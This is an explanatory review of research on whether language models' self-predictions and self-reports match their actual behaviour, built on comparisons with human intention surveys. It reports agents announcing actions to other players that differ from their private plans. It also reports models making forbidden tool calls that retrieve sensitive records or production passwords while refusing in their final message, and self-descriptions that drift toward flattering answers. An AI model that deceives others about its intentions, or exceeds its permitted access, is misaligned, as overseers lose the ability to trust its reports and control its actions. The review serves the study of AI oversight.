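In one of the experiments he reported in 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said yes. When the request came later, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes the experiment.

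The predicted 49% was 18 points above what these people went on to do, but 45 points above what people did who weren't asked to predict. Sherman called such prediction errors self-erasing, because making the prediction brings the behaviour closer to it.

Greenwald's team telephoned students the evening before the 1984 US presidential election and asked roughly half of them whether they expected to vote. All 32 students who were asked said yes. Turnout was 87% among them and 62% among the students who weren't asked, excluding a few who said they had voted elsewhere, which nobody could check. The groups were small, and the callers also asked for the main reason for voting, which may have had its own effect. A similar experiment on registering to vote found a difference of about 10 points, which could have been due to chance.

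*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests. On average, asking people about their intentions or to predict their behaviour increased that behaviour by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.24). An effect of that size would raise the share of people who do something from 40% to about 50%. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviour. The paper found little support for any of the main explanations, including Sherman's idea that predicting an action creates a mental script that people later follow.

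The true effect may be smaller. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on that paper, pointed out that a review of 33 randomised trials on health behaviour had found an effect of only 0.09, which would raise a rate of 40% to about 44%. Both reviews found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. Only one trial in the smaller review had its plans registered in advance, and it found no effect.

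### How an earlier answer can affect a later one

A language model's prediction about itself stays in the text of the conversation, so it can affect everything the model writes afterward. Making the prediction doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds. A new conversation therefore shows what the model does when nobody has asked it for a prediction, as long as the software doesn't carry over notes from the old one.

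Suppose a model cannot predict whether it will give way to a user's pushback, so it answers yes or no at random. With its answer still in the text, it then gives way in 60% of cases after a yes and 20% after a no. The correlation between its answers and its behaviour is about 0.41, entirely because the answers influence the behaviour. The expected correlation between the same answers and its behaviour in new conversations without those answers is zero.

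Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated this kind of influence by choosing the model's first answer for it. He gave 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to the first question, then measured the probability of "yes" to the second. The two conversations differed by a single token that the model hadn't chosen, so any difference in its second answer had to come from the influence of the inserted reply.

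Armstrong measured the influence in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

$$\kappa = \log \text{odds}(\text{yes to second} \mid \text{first was yes}) - \log \text{odds}(\text{yes to second} \mid \text{first was no}).$$

For example, if the first answer raises the probability of a second yes from 40% to 60%, $\kappa$ is 0.81. $\kappa$ is negative if a first yes makes a second yes less likely.

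The inserted answer changed the model's activations, and much of the change followed a pattern common to all the topics. When Armstrong removed that pattern, at most 17% of the answer's influence remained in any model. Removing a random pattern left at least 75% in the 19 models with chat training.

The direction of the influence was harder to predict. The same internal change could push the model towards yes on one question and towards no on another, and this was more common after chat training. In one small model, changing only the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed how the network used the earlier answer. Researchers therefore can't correct for the influence by subtracting a fixed amount. Armstrong's questions were about facts and opinions, and the models never had to act, so his results don't show how much a self-prediction changes what a model does.

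### The same questionnaire in one conversation or two

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared 11 models' answers to a questionnaire with their behaviour on a task. They gave the questionnaire and the task both in the same conversation and in separate ones. Neither part included an instruction to behave consistently.

The questionnaire was based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's attitudes, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control shape their intentions, and that intentions lead to behaviour. Each item was a statement about a specific action, such as intending to flip cards carefully in a particular card game, and the model rated its agreement from 1 to 7 rather than giving a probability.

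There were four tasks:

- Risk-taking: the model plays a card game in which turning over more cards can bring larger gains or a loss.
- Sycophancy: the model answers under social pressure, in a task based on Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity to a wrong majority.
- Honesty: the model reports its confidence in two stages, which tests whether that confidence is reliable.
- Implicit bias: the model takes an association test designed to reveal stereotypes.

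The researchers ran each model about 54 times per task, varying the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and the version of the questionnaire. They then checked whether its behaviour rose and fell with its ratings across these runs. Only these settings change within each task, whereas in Blandfort and Pawar's test the model has to know which situations make an action more likely.

The table shows the average correlations. The last two columns compare the single-conversation runs with the matching separate-conversation runs, first for the ratings and then for the behaviour.

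| Task | Ratings and behaviour, same conversation | Ratings and behaviour, separate conversations | Ratings in both arrangements | Behaviour in both arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

When models gave their ratings and did the tasks in the same conversation, the ratings for the first three tasks had a pooled correlation of +0.40 with behaviour, similar to what studies of people find. When the ratings and tasks were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy disappeared. The models' ratings stayed fairly stable between the two arrangements, but their behaviour changed. The most extreme case was Qwen 235B, whose behaviour in the two arrangements had a correlation of −0.96, which is too strong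 to be random variation. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that asking a model to evaluate a way of behaving can work like a weak instruction to behave that way.

Most of the correlation for honesty remained. A stable tendency from training may affect both what a model reports about its confidence and how it uses confidence, though the researchers call this conclusion provisional. The honesty figures also come from items about the model's attitude, not its intentions. The risk-taking result is harder to interpret because the ratings, which correlated at only 0.23 between the two arrangements, were too unstable to track any behaviour closely.

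On the implicit bias task, models gave more stereotyped answers in the runs where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Based on studies of people, the researchers had expected a negative correlation. The positive correlation was stable across conversations, so someone who knew about it could still use the ratings to predict behaviour, but anyone who took them at face value would expect less bias in the runs that had more.

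When the researchers pooled the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Claude 4.5 Haiku's correlation fell from +0.75 within one conversation to +0.65 across separate ones, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from +0.38 to +0.66. Qwen 235B's fell from +0.72 to −0.14. A high correlation within one conversation therefore doesn't show which models will have one across conversations.

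Answering a questionnaire in the same conversation doesn't always make a model's behaviour match its answers. The researchers also tried the Big Five, a standard questionnaire about broad personality traits such as agreeableness. Even in a shared conversation, the highest correlations between its results and behaviour on the first three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. An earlier answer may need to be about the task itself to affect behaviour much.

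The correlations in separate conversations may be low simply because changing the temperature or the random seed barely affects a model's underlying tendencies, which would leave the ratings little to predict. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues also had the models play 30 different characters. This generally made the ratings more consistent across conversations, but it didn't restore a positive correlation in any model that had lost it. The correlation for sycophancy was still +0.09, and the correlation for honesty fell from +0.53 to +0.38. A developer who gives a chatbot a cautious character may therefore find that it describes itself as more cautious without behaving more cautiously.

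### Does the number describe the model before or after the question?

Asking a model to rate its internal state can also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this for emotional states in *Don't Ask*, recording 100 ten-turn conversations between a simulated user and each of eight models. After every reply, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They also trained probes to estimate each state from the model's activations, so they could compare the rating with the estimated state before and after the question.

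The rating question moved the probe's reading a median of 3.1 standard deviations away from its value after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so the effect wasn't specific to questions about feelings.

The ratings were more closely related to the state after the question than to the state before it. Among the model-emotion pairs with a clear positive relationship, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read afterwards. When the researchers changed the activations along the direction a probe measured, the ratings usually moved the expected way, so the models seemed to use this information. But a rating was often related at least as strongly to the probe for a different emotion as to the probe for its own.

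These results are about emotional states, and Martorell and Bianchi removed each question before continuing the conversation, so the results don't show that asking for a number changes later actions. They are most relevant to self-predictions made in the middle of a task. If someone interrupts an agent to ask how likely it is to break a rule, its answer may partly reflect how it processed the question rather than what it was about to do.

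### Plans stated just before acting

Agents often write down what they will do just before doing it. These statements can be very accurate, but they are usually still in the model's context when it acts, so they may influence the action.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had models play six games in groups of five. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, each played all six games against copies of themselves. Across these 18 combinations of model and game, in about 79% of the cases where an agent didn't do what it had announced, its private plan already differed from the announcement.

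Three of the games had only two possible actions, so the published figures also show how often the action matched the plan. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally and choose a cheap or an expensive dish. In the El Farol game, they choose whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them go. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses heavily unless at least one player volunteers.

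| Game | Model | Action matched private plan | Action matched announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 99.9% | 3.3% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.5% | 73.3% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| El Farol | GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 50.7% |
| El Farol | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 63.4% |
| El Farol | Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 1.4% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 53.7% | 70.8% |
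| Volunteer's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4% | 38.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 90.5% | 34.3% |

The near-perfect matches are weak evidence of self-prediction, because anyone who had watched a few rounds could have predicted the same actions without reading a plan. GPT-5.2 chose the expensive dish in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, and Llama 4 Maverick almost always stayed at home in El Farol. Where behaviour varied more, plans were often wrong, partly because each agent read the others' announcements before acting. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's announcements predicted its actions better than its plans did.

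The table also shows that a model's stated intention can depend on who will read it. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 nearly always told the other players something different from what it had written privately. Accurate private plans are therefore no evidence that a model will be equally accurate when it tells others what it will do.

The experiment can't separate prediction from influence, because the prompt for the final choice repeats the agent's private plan. Researchers would need to run the same games without the plan to find out how much it affects the action. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the choice.

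Yufeng Wang's *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) put statement and action even closer together. In its poker experiment, models wrote their reasoning, then a line stating their decision, then the action, all in one reply. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

The apparent mismatch was much higher, at 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, when software looked for the decision in the free text of the reasoning instead of the labelled line. The software often picked the wrong option because a model might mention that it could call before deciding to raise. A study that extracts self-predictions from prose could therefore mistake reading errors for inconsistent behaviour.

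The models were less reliable at following a rule they had stated. In one version, Haiku estimated its chance of winning, worked out the chance it needed to justify staying in the hand, and wrote down a rule for when to fold, call or raise. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed only 16.7%. Under its rule it should have raised, but it called because it judged its cards too weak. Haiku misapplied its rule in about 11% of the decisions with complete answers, almost always by playing too cautiously. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied its rule in about 3%. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved its errors.

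A model that correctly states its decision just before acting may still be poor at describing the policy it follows. Predicting its behaviour in a whole type of situation is closer to describing a policy, because the model has to predict what it would do before it has the details of a particular case.

### Which test answers which question?

Researchers can measure how well a model predicts its unprompted behaviour only if they ask for the prediction in one conversation and observe the behaviour in another. This separation is especially important when comparing response formats. A model that answers "no" has committed itself to an action more clearly than one that answers "30%", so the two answers could affect its later behaviour differently. If the model predicts and acts in the same conversation, one format might seem more accurate only because it influences the behaviour more. None of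 the studies in this section tested whether this happens.

To find out whether asking changes behaviour, researchers can run the same task with and without first asking the model what it will do. They need many runs to detect a modest effect. If asking lowers the rate of a behaviour from 40% to 30%, about 350 runs in each group would give them an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The comparison by Kocielnik and colleagues comes close to this test, but correlations alone don't show whether the questionnaire made the models more or less sycophantic on average.

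Researchers can adapt Armstrong's method to also test whether the question or the answer has the effect. They could insert "yes" as the model's self-prediction in some runs and "no" in others, and compare both with runs that contain no question. A difference between the yes and no runs would show that the answer matters. If both groups differed from the runs without a question in the same way, being asked would probably matter too.

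When a developer supervises an agent by making it announce each action before taking it, it may not be a problem if the announcement influences the action. The developer needs the two to match, whether because the agent predicted its action correctly or because announcing it changed what the agent did. A test for this purpose should keep the announcement in the conversation, as it would be in use, and include cases where new information arrives before the action, since the agent may then have good reason to change its plan. But passing this test wouldn't show that the model can predict its behaviour in a situation it has not yet faced.

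## Where does the comparison with human intention surveys fail?

For decades, psychologists have tested the link between stated intentions and behaviour by asking people whether they intend to do something and later recording whether they did it. A self-prediction test looks like the same procedure with a language model as the respondent.

If the comparison holds, the human results are encouraging. In a 2001 meta-analysis of studies based on the theory of planned behaviour, Armitage and Conner found an average correlation of 0.47 between intentions and behaviour. If half of a group intend to act and half of the group act, that correlation means nearly three-quarters of the intenders act, compared with about a quarter of the others.

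Predictions improve when the question describes the same act that the researcher later records. Psychologists usually say the two should match in target, action, context and time. In a 1979 study, Davidson and Jaccard asked women about their attitudes and recorded over two years whether they used the contraceptive pill. Attitudes to birth control in general correlated with pill use at only 0.08, while attitudes to using the pill in the next two years correlated at 0.57.

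These correlations don't show that intentions cause behaviour, so Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments in which an intervention had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36. They concluded that intentions control behaviour much less than the correlations had suggested. But if a full standard deviation of intention goes with 0.47 of a standard deviation of behaviour, a change of 0.66 should produce about 0.31, which is close to the 0.36 they found. The contrast looks large in terms of explained variation because a correlation of 0.47 explains 22% and a difference of 0.36 explains only about 3%. The experiments do clearly show that a change in what people say they will do produces a smaller change in what they do.

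### One act or a hundred runs

If a household gives itself a 30% chance of buying a car and then buys one, that single purchase doesn't show whether 30% was accurate. Survey researchers therefore have to pool respondents and check whether about 30% of the households that said 30% bought a car. A survey never reveals anyone's true probability, which is also why Manski needed his bounds.

Researchers can put a model through the same situation 100 times. If the model acts in 30 of the runs, its true rate of acting is probably between 22% and 40%.

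This changes what counts as a good correlation. Suppose that people's chances of acting range evenly from 0 to 1, and that everyone knows their own chance exactly. Each person acts or doesn't act once, so $n$ is 1 in the formula for the noise ceiling:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{1/12}{1/12 + 1/6}} \approx 0.58.$$

Here 1/12 is the variance of the chances and 1/6 is the average of $p(1-p)$. For a model with the same spread of rates and 100 runs per condition, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.99. A correlation of 0.47 would therefore be close to the ceiling for these people but less than half the ceiling for the model. Some human studies record how often people do something, which raises their ceiling, but the human average is still a poor benchmark for models.

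Models can also vary much less across repeated runs than people vary from one another. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models everyday dilemmas and sampled each model's advice 20 times per dilemma. It also asked ten people which of two actions was better. Even when the people were evenly divided, on average more than 91% of a model's replies recommended the same action. The prompt told models to pick one action and use at most two sentences, which may have made their replies more consistent.

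For a single dilemma of this kind, a percentage adds little to a yes or no. By the algebra in the second section, an exact probability would improve the Brier score by less than 0.045 on average over the correct yes-or-no answer, compared with 0.25 when behaviour is evenly split. Percentages are more useful for a class of situations, because a model whose choice is nearly certain in each situation may still choose differently from one to the next.

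### What can change between the answer and the act

A person answering an intentions survey has to allow for later changes, such as illness, a pay rise or a change of mind. A language model doesn't change between the question and the test unless its developer updates it, so its uncertainty comes from the random choice of tokens and any details of the test prompt that the question omits.

A long task brings something like new events, because users reply and tools return results. But researchers can set these in advance or replay them, which they can't do with the events in a person's next six months.

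A model's behaviour can depend heavily on details that the question leaves out. In *Mind the GAP* (unrelated to the similarly titled study by Mahajan's team), Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools that could retrieve sensitive records, then requested data that the models should not have retrieved. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.2 made no forbidden tool call in 31% of runs. The figure rose to 73% when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, and fell to 16% when it encouraged the model to use its tools. A single prediction from GPT-5.2 about "requests like this" could be exactly right for one of these prompts and wrong by 57 percentage points for another.

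### Remembering an intention

A person who is asked how often they will exercise next month can think back to last month. They will also remember their answer, and may go for a run because they said they would. A model in a new conversation has no record of its past behaviour or its earlier prediction unless the prompt supplies one.

The human correlation of 0.47 includes the effect of any effort people make to keep their word. The closest equivalent for a model is acting with its prediction still in the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues found correlations similar to those in human studies when models answered the questionnaire and did the task in one conversation, but much weaker correlations when they did them in separate conversations. The human evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a correlation of 0.47 when a model acts without its prediction in the conversation.

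A model can have stable tendencies without memory, because the same weights produce its behaviour in every conversation. But it can't carry a resolution from one conversation to the next. An agent whose software saves notes between sessions is closer to the human case. Researchers would have to test it with and without its notes, since the results could be quite different.

### Why repeated runs are not respondents

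A survey of 1,000 people can give a good estimate of the group's behaviour even if most of them are wrong about themselves, as long as their overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel out. Asking one model 1,000 times doesn't have this benefit. If the model's average prediction is that it gives way in 10% of exchanges, and the true rate is 40%, asking more times only measures the mistaken prediction more precisely.

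Counting runs as respondents also makes weak results look convincing. Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked each model every question 30 times. If the 750 answers to a question came from independent respondents, a correlation would have a standard error of about 0.04, and even a correlation of 0.09 would be statistically significant. With 25 respondents, the standard error is about 0.2. Contreras gives each model the same total weight however many times it answers. He adds that even 25 overstates the number of independent respondents, because models from the same developer share training data and methods.

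Even a group of different models gives less varied answers than people do. When Taubenfeld's team took one answer from each of ten models in different series, at least 83% of the answers agreed on average, including in dilemmas that divided people evenly.

A correlation across respondents also measures something different from a correlation across situations. Suppose one model predicts rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in three conditions and acts at rates of 30%, 40% and 50%. Another predicts 40%, 50% and 60% but acts at 10%, 20% and 30%. Both rank their own conditions perfectly, but the second model predicts more of the behaviour than the first and shows less of it. Pochampally found a milder version of this pattern, where models' judgments helped to predict which scenarios they would use a tool in but not which models would use it most. Most personality surveys compare respondents, so a poor result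 from one doesn't show that a model can't tell which situations make it misbehave.

### What happened when models took questionnaires

Contreras wanted to know whether earlier questionnaires had failed because they were written for people. He wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. The answers fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

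The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings explains only part of this, since it would still have allowed correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but its interval also included zero.

Contreras used two question formats to measure the same tendencies. In one, the model rated a statement about itself from 1 to 5, and in the other it chose between four responses to a scenario. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −0.07). He didn't test which format predicted behaviour better with everything else held constant.

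Models' self-rated responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from other language models but only 0.18 with ratings from people. The difference was barely statistically significant and was one of several comparisons, so it needs repeating. If it is confirmed, using language models to grade behaviour could make self-reports look more accurate than people would judge them to be.

These questions were about general habits, while the ratings came from replies to 20 particular prompts. Psychologists would also expect a weak relationship in people when the questions are so much more general than the behaviour being rated. Taubenfeld and colleagues tried to match the questions and behaviour more closely. They took statements from questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote them as statements about the advice a model gives. They then turned each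 statement into up to 16 dilemmas, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. Three people checked every dilemma.

In one dilemma, for example, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking, but all ten people who judged it preferred waiting. For the comparison with self-reports, the researchers used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, because a model might depart from its usual tendency when one answer is clearly better.

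All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, since the midpoint of a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to a rate of 50%. The rankings are better evidence, because models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably go with advice that matched it, and for several traits the relationship was negative. The researchers interpret the negative results as a lack of any reliable relationship, so reversing a model's answers wouldn't make them good predictions.

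The earlier study *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' scores on standard personality questionnaires with their behaviour on tasks involving risk, bias, honesty and sycophancy. About 24% of the relationships between scores and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from human studies, when chance would give 50%. The 52% figure mainly shows that researchers can't assume the human pattern holds for models, because a relationship that runs the opposite way could still help predict behaviour if it were stable.

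Han and colleagues also ran experiments similar to Webb and Sheeran's. They prompted models to take on an agreeable or a self-controlled character, using three styles of instruction. The prompts strongly changed how the models described themselves, as intended. The self-controlled character had no significant effect on risk-taking in any style, and the agreeable one had only weak and inconsistent effects on sycophancy. In people, a change in intention produced a change in behaviour about half as large, measured in standard deviations, whereas a prompt could change a model's description of itself with almost no effect on its behaviour.

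### When stated preferences do predict behaviour

Some of a model's statements do predict what it does in other conversations. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models which recipient they preferred in every pair of 72 potential donation recipients, and ranked the recipients by their answers. They then measured behaviour in separate queries, without telling the models to act on their preferences.

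The table shows rank correlations with the models' stated preferences. For refusals, a positive value means the model refused more often when its stated preference for the recipients was weaker.

| Behaviour | Correlation with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients a user should donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Advice on how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
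| Refusals to give donation advice | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five models |
| Accuracy on reading questions that earn money for a recipient | Positive in two models, negative in one, no clear relationship in two |

The results fit the human finding about matching. Asking "Which do you prefer?" is very close to asking "Which should I donate to?", so the first two correlations are evidence of consistency more than of foresight. The refusals are better evidence that a stated preference can predict a different kind of behaviour, and nothing carried over between queries to produce that relationship.

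A high correlation can also accompany a very small difference in accuracy. In one model, accuracy correlated with preference at 0.64 but rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on harder tasks that required tools, but they tested only the five most and five least preferred recipients, too few to detect a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive the donation, so the effect may also occur in tasks with tools.

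Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the effect on effort more directly. For each of seven models, they ranked outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries, by how strongly the model preferred them. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used to make them. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which the best entry would bring about an outcome that ranked high or low for that model.

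Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry with the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since the entries they wrote when told to try hard were preferred in 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no outcome attached.

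Zhou and Ackerman didn't ask the models whether a favoured outcome would improve their work, so the models made no wrong prediction. The mistake would be a researcher's assumption that a preference also motivates effort. That assumption is often reasonable for people, but a model's choice between two outcomes is direct evidence only of how it makes that kind of choice.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit with methods from behavioural economics. Models appeared to show more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment in standard tests of preferences than in strategic games. The tests consist of one-off decisions, and researchers had checked only in people that these decisions correlate with behaviour in games.

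### Refusing in words while calling the tool

In most human surveys it is clear what counts as the act, such as buying a car or voting. An agent, however, can refuse a request in text and carry it out through a tool call in the same run. The table gives the percentage of runs in which Cartagena and Teixeira found that the model attempted a forbidden call, then refused in its final message without revealing personal data.

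| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

Most of these figures are low, partly because many models seldom refused. But when the prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals (211 of 266) followed a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's.

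The researchers scored the message that came after all the tool calls, so the refusals weren't predictions. A model might retrieve patient records, read them, and then decline to show them to the user. That would break a rule against looking at the records, but it is consistent with a decision to keep them from the user.

The distinction affects how a self-prediction is scored. If GPT-5.2 had predicted that it would refuse these requests, then with the prompt that encouraged tool use, it would have been right in about 35% of runs judged by the final message, but in only 16% judged by whether it avoided forbidden calls. Developers usually need to predict the calls when an agent can move data or delete files.

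A general statement of good intentions was also compatible with many different actions. In one run, Claude reasoned that a request was an attempt to manipulate it and that it should follow proper security practices. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user was allowed to have them. In an exploratory analysis, a keyword search put 222 of Claude's 254 failures in a similar category, but the search's accuracy is unknown, so the count is only a rough guide.

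### What to keep from the surveys

It still helps to match the question to the act, but the details to match are different. For an agent, the target might be a particular database and the action a particular tool call. The context includes the system prompt, the available tools and the earlier messages. The time corresponds more to a version of the model and its settings than to a date. The question "Would you misuse patient data?" specifies almost none of these details. A better question would give the system prompt and the request, then ask in how many of 100 runs the model would call the tool that retrieves patient records.

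Juster's argument for asking about chances also applies to models, because it doesn't depend on human psychology. But a model doesn't have months of indecision, as the voters in August did, so researchers should first check that its behaviour varies enough, either between runs or across the situations that the question covers.

Survey researchers also expect people to give answers that make them look good, as they did when Sherman asked about collecting for charity. The same caution applies to models. Contreras cites earlier work in which models' answers to a personality questionnaire became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they answered more questions. The shifts were larger in more capable models.

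It can be hard to know in advance which answer a model will treat as flattering. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, even though caution might seem desirable in an AI system, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Researchers therefore need measurements of a model's own behaviour before they adjust its answers up or down. Contreras started a new conversation for each question, which should prevent the shift that builds up over a long questionnaire, but the models' self-descriptions still barely matched their behaviour.
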